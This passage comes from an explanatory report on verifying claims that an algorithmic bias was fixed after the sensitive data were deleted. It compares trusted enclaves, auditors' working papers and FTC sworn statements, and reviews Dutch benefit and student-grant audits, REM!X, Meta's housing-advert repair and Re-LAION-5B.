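Anyone who obtained an enclave's signing key could sign a record of a test that never took place, so the officer has to trust the chip maker to keep the keys secret. The officer also has to trust the program, because its hash shows that nobody altered it but not that it counts correctly. Duddu and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify which programs may be used to support which claims.

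As with zero-knowledge proofs, the biggest problem is the test file, because the applicants may be invented or their ethnicity labels false. The lender could also hide tests that went badly. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave publish its results in a public log, but their threat model excludes attackers who block the enclave's connection, which the lender could do because it controls the network. To expose hidden tests, the program could reserve a numbered entry in the log before it accepts any data, so that an abandoned test would leave the entry empty.

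Researchers have repeatedly broken hardware of this kind, in some cases by extracting the signing keys. The lender may need its record for ten years, and by then someone may well be able to forge one. As with a zero-knowledge proof, an outside timestamp would protect a record made before the weakness became known, unless someone had already found it in secret. The record identifies the chip's firmware version, so the officer can look up any weaknesses discovered in it since. The lender should also archive the maker's certificates and its list of withdrawn keys, because the maker may stop supplying them. A later break can't expose the ethnicity data, because the enclave will have erased its copy long before.

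Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips, so each reader can decide later which to trust. But a weakness in any one of the chips could leak the data. This matters less if the lender runs the test on its own computers, where the ethnicity file is already stored.

### An auditor who sees the data

An auditor can investigate things that a chip can't. They can ask how the lender chose its applicants, interview the engineers about discarded versions, and look for forgotten backups after the deletion. The AI Act bars other parties from accessing the ethnicity file, so an outside auditor can't open it, and this kind of inspection is mainly for regulators and for developers whose data fall under other rules. Where the law allows it, the auditor could recount the 160 and the 104, sign a report, and watch the lender delete the file. How useful that report is to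 a successor depends on what the auditor wrote down.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States, has detailed rules for working papers, the auditor's record of what they did and found. Under the version of its *AS 1215* that takes effect on 15 December 2026, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to tell from these papers who did what work, when and with what result. The standard's list of possible readers includes successor auditors and representatives of a party to an acquisition, such as our risk officer.

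The auditor must also keep information that contradicts their conclusion, such as a table in a bias audit showing that the gap had widened among older applicants. If someone later questions whether the auditor carried out a step, an oral explanation alone is not enough. The auditor has 14 days after releasing the report to assemble the papers and may not remove anything after that. Anyone who adds to them must give their name, the date and the reason.

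The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires auditors to keep their audit papers for seven years, according to the PCAOB's notes on the standard. Congress passed the act in 2002, after Arthur Andersen had shredded documents from its audits of the energy company Enron.

A bias auditor who copied these rules would have to leave ethnicity out of the working papers from the start or retain it for seven years. Under the standard, auditors have to identify the items they inspected, but can do so by naming the source and the selection rule, such as every 40th invoice in a journal, starting with number 452. To leave ethnicity out, a bias auditor could likewise write "all applicants from January to June whom the lender judged creditworthy", without listing anyone.

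The comparison with financial auditing fails when a successor wants to repeat the work. A new financial auditor can usually go back to the company's books and find invoice 452. Our officer can find the loan application but not the applicant's ethnicity, so they can follow the auditor's count but can't redo it.

### Sworn statements to the FTC

Some regulators accept a company's sworn statement that it has deleted data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has accepted such statements in orders that cover models as well as data.

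Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the JOLT Digest, it used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses under another name, now Paravision. The FTC alleged that Everalbum promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in its shops. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations. The table compares the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum and its *Decision and Order* on Rite Aid.

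| | Everalbum, 2021 | Rite Aid, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What it had to delete | Photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, within 30 days. Face data created without consent, and any model developed even partly from users' biometric data, within 90 days. | Photos and videos of customers from the face recognition system, and any data or models derived from them, within 45 days. |
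| Copies held by others | No separate rule | Rite Aid had to tell recipients other than government bodies to delete their copies, and forward their replies to the FTC. |
| Evidence of deletion | Statements sworn under penalty of perjury | A statement sworn under penalty of perjury |
| What it could keep | Anything that a law, a court or a government agency required, if it described this in the sworn statement | Anything that the law prohibited it from deleting |
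| Compliance records | Created for ten years, each kept for five | Created for 20 years, each kept for five, including any that suggest a violation |
| How the FTC can check | Further sworn reports and records on request, interviews and undercover enquiries | The same, plus questioning under oath and a yearly certification from the chief executive |

Both orders last at least 20 years. The Rite Aid order also requires an outside assessment of the company's data security every two years. The assessor may not rely mainly on what managers say and must report how many hours each team member worked. But the assessments don't cover the deletion, so the FTC has only Rite Aid's sworn statement and the replies from other recipients as evidence of it.

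A duty to keep records doesn't guarantee that a company will keep them. Rite Aid was already under an FTC order from 2010, and the FTC alleged that it had failed to maintain written records of its security programme and to hand over documents that called its compliance into question. The FTC noted that the company was going through bankruptcy when it settled, and the threat of a fine is less of a deterrent to a company that can't pay its debts.

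Deleting a model takes away what a company gained from misusing data, and FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called this part of the Everalbum settlement an "important course correction". Deletion also makes later claims harder to check. JD Supra reports that Paravision said its newest model used none of the Ever users' data. An outsider testing this claim would start with the photos or the old model, but the order required the company to destroy the old model and many of the photos.

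Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain that it is extremely hard to verify where training data came from by examining the trained model alone. They use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone does to ensure that the disclosures are accurate. The Everalbum order might have allowed a partial solution. It let the company keep material that a government agency requested, so the FTC could perhaps have asked for a sealed copy of the old model for later tests.

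Rite Aid may not use face recognition in its shops for five years. If it uses any other biometric security system during that time, or returns to face recognition later, it must test the system at least once a year, on people who have consented, for differences in error rates by race, sex, age and disability. These tests would show whether a new system was fair, but they couldn't show whether it was an improvement, because the old models are gone and can't be tested for comparison.

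### Who can lie and who is liable

| | Enclave's record | Auditor's report | Sworn statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could make it false | The lender, with false data, or anyone with a stolen signing key | The auditor, or a lender that misleads the auditor | The person who signs it |
| Who is liable | The lender for the data. The chip maker's liability probably depends on its contracts. | The auditor and their firm | The signatory for perjury, and the company for breaking the order |
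| What a successor can repeat | The signature check, and the same program on archived models with new applicants | The reasoning in the working papers | Nothing, though a regulator can question the signatory |

None of the three lets a successor count the original refusals again. An enclave's record is the hardest to change afterwards, but if its count is wrong, it may be difficult to find anyone to hold responsible. It is easy to lie in a sworn statement, but the statement names a person who could be prosecuted.

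An auditor and an enclave can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The auditor could check where the test file came from and read the program before the lender starts the enclave. The auditor then couldn't misreport the count, and if the auditor had recorded the file's hash, the lender couldn't swap the file after the inspection. The auditor and the lender could still collude to use a false file.

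### Auditors paid by the firm they audit

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants more work a reason to be lenient. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants hired their own auditors as usual, and these auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. An auditor hired by our lender might be similarly tempted to report a gap of 1.9 points if the lender had promised a gap below two.

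The usual defence of the system, that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any single fee, is weaker when the client deletes the data. Auditors risk their reputation only if someone might discover the error, and after the deletion hardly anyone can. Arthur Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal also suggests that the penalty is real but doesn't always deter auditors.

Regulators can let a company fund its audits while reducing its influence over the auditor. Rite Aid pays for its assessments and proposes the assessors, but an FTC official must approve each one. The assessor must keep the relevant documents for five years and may not withhold any from the FTC as confidential. The Gujarat system goes further, because the company neither chooses the auditor nor pays them directly. Adopting it would require a regulator to run the fund that pays auditors and maintain a list of qualified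 ones.

Schnabl and colleagues see this kind of testing as a way to move the cost of audits from regulators to developers, and an enclave's count doesn't depend on who pays for it. But the lender would still need a person to vouch for the test file, and an auditor hoping for another contract might overlook 45 swapped ethnicity labels. A regulator could discourage this by rechecking the labels in a random sample of audits, if it did so before the lenders deleted their files.

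## Cases in which a system was checked without the original data

Outsiders have had to judge systems without the data that an ideal audit would use. In three well-documented cases (a Dutch model for childcare benefits, a Dutch model for student grants and a health app called REM!X), auditors looked for a past flaw and had no repaired version to test. In two others (Meta's delivery of housing adverts and the image dataset LAION-5B), the developer had made a repair and outsiders helped to check it. None of the five matches our lender's situation exactly, because no developer collected people's ethnicity, used it to fix a model and then deleted it. The data were missing for other reasons, but the auditors faced much the same problem.

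### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office ran a risk model every month to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits officials should examine by hand. The office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Several dozen people complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) that the office had discriminated against them because of their origin.

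College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022) explains that the Institute analysed a record for every person who received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and in 2018 (664,036), and that its main comparison was by origin. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, likewise describes a request for data on all recipients in those two years. The Institute's staff did the analysis on the benefits office's laptops, and the office checked their code but didn't see how they interpreted the results. Zaccour and colleagues mistakenly cite the investigation as an audit based solely on confusion matrices comparing men and women.

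The records didn't include ethnicity, so the Institute counted people as being of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, even alongside a Dutch one, or if they had moved to the Netherlands after 1 January 1989. It used the date of their citizen service number to infer when they had moved. Everyone else counted as Dutch, including the Dutch-born daughter of immigrants if she had only Dutch nationality. If officials treated people like her worse because of their surnames, the gap between the groups would look smaller than it was.

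The substitute depended partly on records of second nationalities, which the Dutch data protection authority had found the office kept illegally. If the office had obeyed the law, the Institute might have had less data to work with.

| How the office chose people to check | Dutch origin, 2014 | Foreign origin, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2014 | Dutch origin, 2018 | Foreign origin, 2018 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
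|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.39 | 0.16% | 0.91% | 5.74 |
| Rule for high payments | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.60 | 0.61% | 2.13% | 3.52 |
| Fraud team | 0.07% | 1.05% | 16.10 | Disbanded | Disbanded | None |

The percentages are the shares of each group that the office selected. The odds ratio divides one group's odds of selection by the other's, and because selection was rare, it is close to the ratio of the two percentages. The Institute had individual records, so it could also break down the combined results for all the checks by sex, number of children and type of childcare. In every subgroup, people of foreign origin were more likely to face a check.

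The Institute concluded that there was enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination. In each complaint, the benefits office therefore has to prove that it did not discriminate. The Institute didn't investigate why the gap existed. Its data recorded whom the office selected but not whose applications contained mistakes, so it couldn't calculate an error rate like our lender's.

An organisation with poor records will struggle to rebut a presumption of this kind. The Dutch finance ministry told parliament that it couldn't guarantee it had found all the risk model's documents, because most were working papers that nobody had stored in a central archive. A developer that deletes everything about a fix may therefore weaken its own defence.

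In the 2018 figures, the risk model's gap was 0.75 percentage points, down 68% from 2.36. The odds ratio fell by only about a third, because the model selected fewer people from both groups. A developer that chose its measure after seeing these results could report whichever looked better. The figures also can't show whether a repair narrowed the gap, since the office had changed its methods and many of the recipients were different. The office stopped using the model in 2019, so there was no corrected version to compare with the old one.

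### Student grants and the national statistics office

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays larger grants to students who live away from home. Between 2012 and 2023 it used a risk score to help choose which of these students to check for false addresses. The score used a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' home, as in van Bekkum's example, which is based on this case.

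DUO didn't have data on its students' ethnicity, so Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examined the system, first tested for bias against groups that discrimination law doesn't specifically protect. Van Bekkum thinks such a test can give an initial impression. It might show that DUO checked vocational students unusually often, but whether this disadvantaged an ethnic group depends on who attends vocational courses.

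Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode couldn't settle the question either. Van Bekkum explains that they describe the general population, which probably differs from the students who receive grants. If most of a district's pensioners were of Dutch origin but most of its students were not, the district average would be misleading.

In a 2024 follow-up, Algorithm Audit obtained group totals from Statistics Netherlands, which can work out people's migration background from the population register. The auditors could then compare students by origin without learning any individual's background. Students with a non-European migration background were more likely to receive a high risk score and face a check. Our lender could try the same arrangement, though a private company might not get the same help.

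Other investigations reached similar conclusions. The consultancy PwC told the education ministry in March 2024 that DUO's algorithm had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) reports that students from racialised groups and those in vocational education were more likely to be investigated.

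In 2025 Floris Holstege and colleagues tried another substitute on DUO's records of more than 250,000 students. They used a clustering program that looks for groups with unusual outcomes without using data on anyone's origin. It highlighted disparities already found in the statistics office's data, but their simulations showed that it can mislead an auditor who has no such data for comparison. A successor could use it to decide where to look, but not to confirm that a gap has closed.

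The evidence that DUO's system treated groups unequally is therefore strong. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the government set aside €61 million in 2024 to repay students. DUO had stopped using the risk score by then, and these studies don't show whether the checks that replaced it are fair. Statistics Netherlands could supply new totals to answer that if someone requested them.

### A health app without user data

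REM!X was an app from Alpha Health, part of the telecoms company Telefónica. It asked users how they felt and how they wanted to feel, then suggested activities such as meeting friends or going for a walk. Its main algorithm ranked activities by popularity, with some randomness. The consultancy Eticas audited it in 2019 with a researcher from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, and Alpha had discontinued the app by the time the report came out.

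*Ethics Audit* (Martín Zamorano, Galdon Clavell and colleagues, 2020) explains that the auditors had planned an ordinary bias test. They would sort users into groups, decide which groups needed protection, choose measures of bias and compare the results. They couldn't do this because Alpha had removed data on gender, age, education and location to comply with data minimisation, partly on the auditors' own advice.

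The auditors used indirect evidence instead. They interviewed Alpha's staff, read the app's recommendations, and studied a report on how long people of different ages and genders kept using it. They also analysed 206 comments in Google's app store. Earlier user tests helped little because each had fewer than eight participants and recorded no useful information on protected groups.

This evidence could suggest problems but couldn't confirm them. For example, the app recommended painting your nails, but the auditors couldn't tell whether it showed this to women more often than to men. They identified 61 commenters as women and about 23 as men, which suggested that women might outnumber men among the users. If so, a popularity ranking could come to favour women's tastes and drive men away, even though the app had no data on gender. This was only a hypothesis, because people who write comments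 may not be typical users.

Martín Zamorano and colleagues found no direct evidence of unfair bias and judged the risk to be low. They decided that a trial with real users would be disproportionate, because it would mean collecting the sensitive data that Alpha had just removed. That is reasonable for an app that suggests going for a walk, but would be much harder to defend for a lender. The finding is also weak evidence that the app was fair, since the auditors had no data that could have shown bias directly. They acknowledge that removing the data reduced the risk of discrimination but also made any discrimination harder to detect.

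Galdon Clavell, Martín Zamorano and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Algorithms*, use the case to discuss the risks of data minimisation. The indirect evidence helped them identify four areas where discrimination was still possible, but they regard it as only a partial remedy for the missing data. Oliver Smith, a co-author, was Alpha's head of ethics, so the account isn't entirely independent.

The audit report advises developers to collect protected attributes before deploying a system, even if they don't intend to keep them for long. It also recommends trials with more than 200 people. A trial of 100 women and 100 men would detect only large differences. If the app gave about half of each group a useful suggestion, the margin of error on the gap would be about 14 percentage points.

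The auditors never established a flaw in REM!X, so there was no fix to check. A later auditor couldn't run the missing test, because the app no longer exists.

### Housing adverts on Facebook

In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues placed housing adverts on Facebook and found that its system showed them to audiences with different racial make-ups, even when every advert had the same target audience. The US Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, for discrimination in housing adverts and settled the case in June 2022. Meta agreed to change how it delivers these adverts, a fix that outsiders could check.

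While a housing advert is running, Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people who have seen it with everyone eligible to see it. If one group's share of the views is too low, the system adjusts Meta's bidding for further views. The variance is the share of views that would have to go to a different group for the two audiences to match. If women make up half the eligible audience but receive 42% of the views, the variance for sex is 8%.

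In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for the end of that year. The variance had to be 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of the housing adverts covered, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81%. Guidehouse, a consultancy, was to verify Meta's compliance.

The missing data in this case were users' race, which Meta doesn't ask for. Meta estimates it from surnames and places of residence, and adds noise to the figures to protect privacy. Errors in such estimates can hide part of a gap. Suppose there are two groups and 20% of the labels in each are wrong, with the errors unrelated to who sees the advert. The measured variance is then

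(1 − 2 × 0.2) × true variance

or 60% of the true figure. A true variance of 15% would appear as 9% and meet the target unless somebody corrected for the errors. Because the errors shrink the figures from before and after the repair by the same factor, the estimates are better evidence of an improvement than of how much variance remains.

Imana and colleagues tested Meta's repair with real adverts, using only the tools available to an ordinary advertiser. They found that the new system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also criticised Meta for not telling the reviewer how much noise it added.

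They also criticize the settlement for counting views instead of people. If 5,000 white users see an advert once and 1,000 Black users see it five times, each group has 5,000 views and the measured variance is zero, but the advert has reached five times as many white people. The terms also allowed Meta to narrow the gap by showing housing adverts to fewer people overall, and to apply the program only to small advertisers.

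There is good evidence that Meta changed its system and reduced the agreed measure of variance, but weaker evidence that people now have more equal access to housing adverts. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. After that, anyone checking whether the fix still works has to rely on Meta or run new experiments.

### Illegal images in a training dataset

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B in 2022. The dataset contains captions and links to nearly six billion images on the web, but not the images themselves. Developers used those images to train image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 of the dataset's entries linked to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, and LAION withdrew the dataset.

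An auditor generally can't keep a test set of child sexual abuse images, because possessing them is a crime. A few organisations, including Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, are allowed to handle them to get them removed from the web, and keep lists of links and image hashes. LAION compared its dataset with these lists without having to view or store the images. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed to lead to abuse images, and released the corrected dataset as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. Many of the links were probably already dead.

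This is strong evidence that LAION removed the images on the lists, but some illegal images may remain. Thiel had 2,218 suspected but unconfirmed entries, and LAION removed only 1,228 links beyond the confirmed ones, so at least 990 of the suspected entries didn't match the lists. These may include legal pictures, dead links, and illegal pictures that nobody had catalogued.

An ordinary hash no longer matches once someone crops or recompresses a picture. PhotoDNA, which Thiel used, can recognise many altered copies, but it still needs a known original to compare them with.

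LAION repaired its dataset, but developers who trained image generators on the old version still have those models, and other people may have kept copies of the old links. Re-LAION-5B therefore supports a claim about the data available for future training, but it can't show that an existing model has lost anything it learned from the illegal images.

### Why some checks worked better

The cases provide very different amounts of evidence for the four parts of a fix claim.

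| Case | The flaw existed | The system changed | The change removed the flaw | The flaw is still absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefits | Yes, as a gap in who faced checks | Yes, the office withdrew the model | No repaired version to test | Not tested |
| DUO | Yes, by migration background | Yes, DUO stopped using the score | No repaired version to test | Not tested |
| REM!X | Not shown | Alpha discontinued the app | No fix to test | No app to test |
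| Meta | Yes, from outside experiments | Yes | Partly, by the agreed measure | Needs new tests once oversight ends |
| Re-LAION-5B | Yes, for the confirmed images | Yes | Yes, for images on the lists | Depends on new lists, and unknown for older models |

In Meta's case, both sides had set the target before the results came in, so Meta couldn't switch to a more flattering measure afterwards, as someone could with the childcare figures. But a fixed measure can be the wrong one, and a developer will naturally build its repair to satisfy it. Imana and colleagues found the problems with counting views because they were free to measure something else. A lender should therefore commit to its main measure in advance and save enough information for others to calculate different ones.

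In the DUO and LAION cases, it helped most that outside organisations held the sensitive data. Statistics Netherlands held data on the students' origins and the child protection organisations held data on the illegal images, so neither the developer nor the auditor needed a copy. These bodies also had no obvious interest in a favourable result. Meta's reviewer was in a weaker position because it depended on estimates and noisy totals that Meta had produced.

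Measuring again is also easier when an outside party holds the data. Anyone with permission to use a newer list can compare it with Re-LAION-5B, and Statistics Netherlands could count DUO's checks by origin every year. The settlement with Meta required repeated measurement, but only for a limited time. In the childcare case, the Institute's measurements of two separate years showed that the disparity had persisted, but not whether any particular change had reduced it.

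### How often fixes fail

These cases can't show how often fixes fail. Only two involve a repair that somebody checked, and both repairs seem to have worked at least in part. Even if they were a random sample, two successes would be weak evidence, because if half of all fixes failed, two chosen at random would still both work a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one fix in ten fails, an investigator would have to check 29 at random and find that all of them had worked.

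These cases are also not a random sample. The two Dutch systems became public scandals, Meta faced a lawsuit, and an outside researcher exposed the problem with LAION-5B. Alpha chose to publish its audit, and a company with a worse result might not have. A lender that quietly repairs its model and deletes the data is unlikely to appear among them, whether or not the repair worked.

The cases can't be used to rank the methods by reliability, because each concerns a different kind of system and flaw. The indirect evidence about REM!X was weak, but nobody knows whether a full test would have contradicted it. To estimate how often fixes fail, a regulator would need a list of all the fixes developers claim to have made, and would have to check a random sample before the developers deleted their data.
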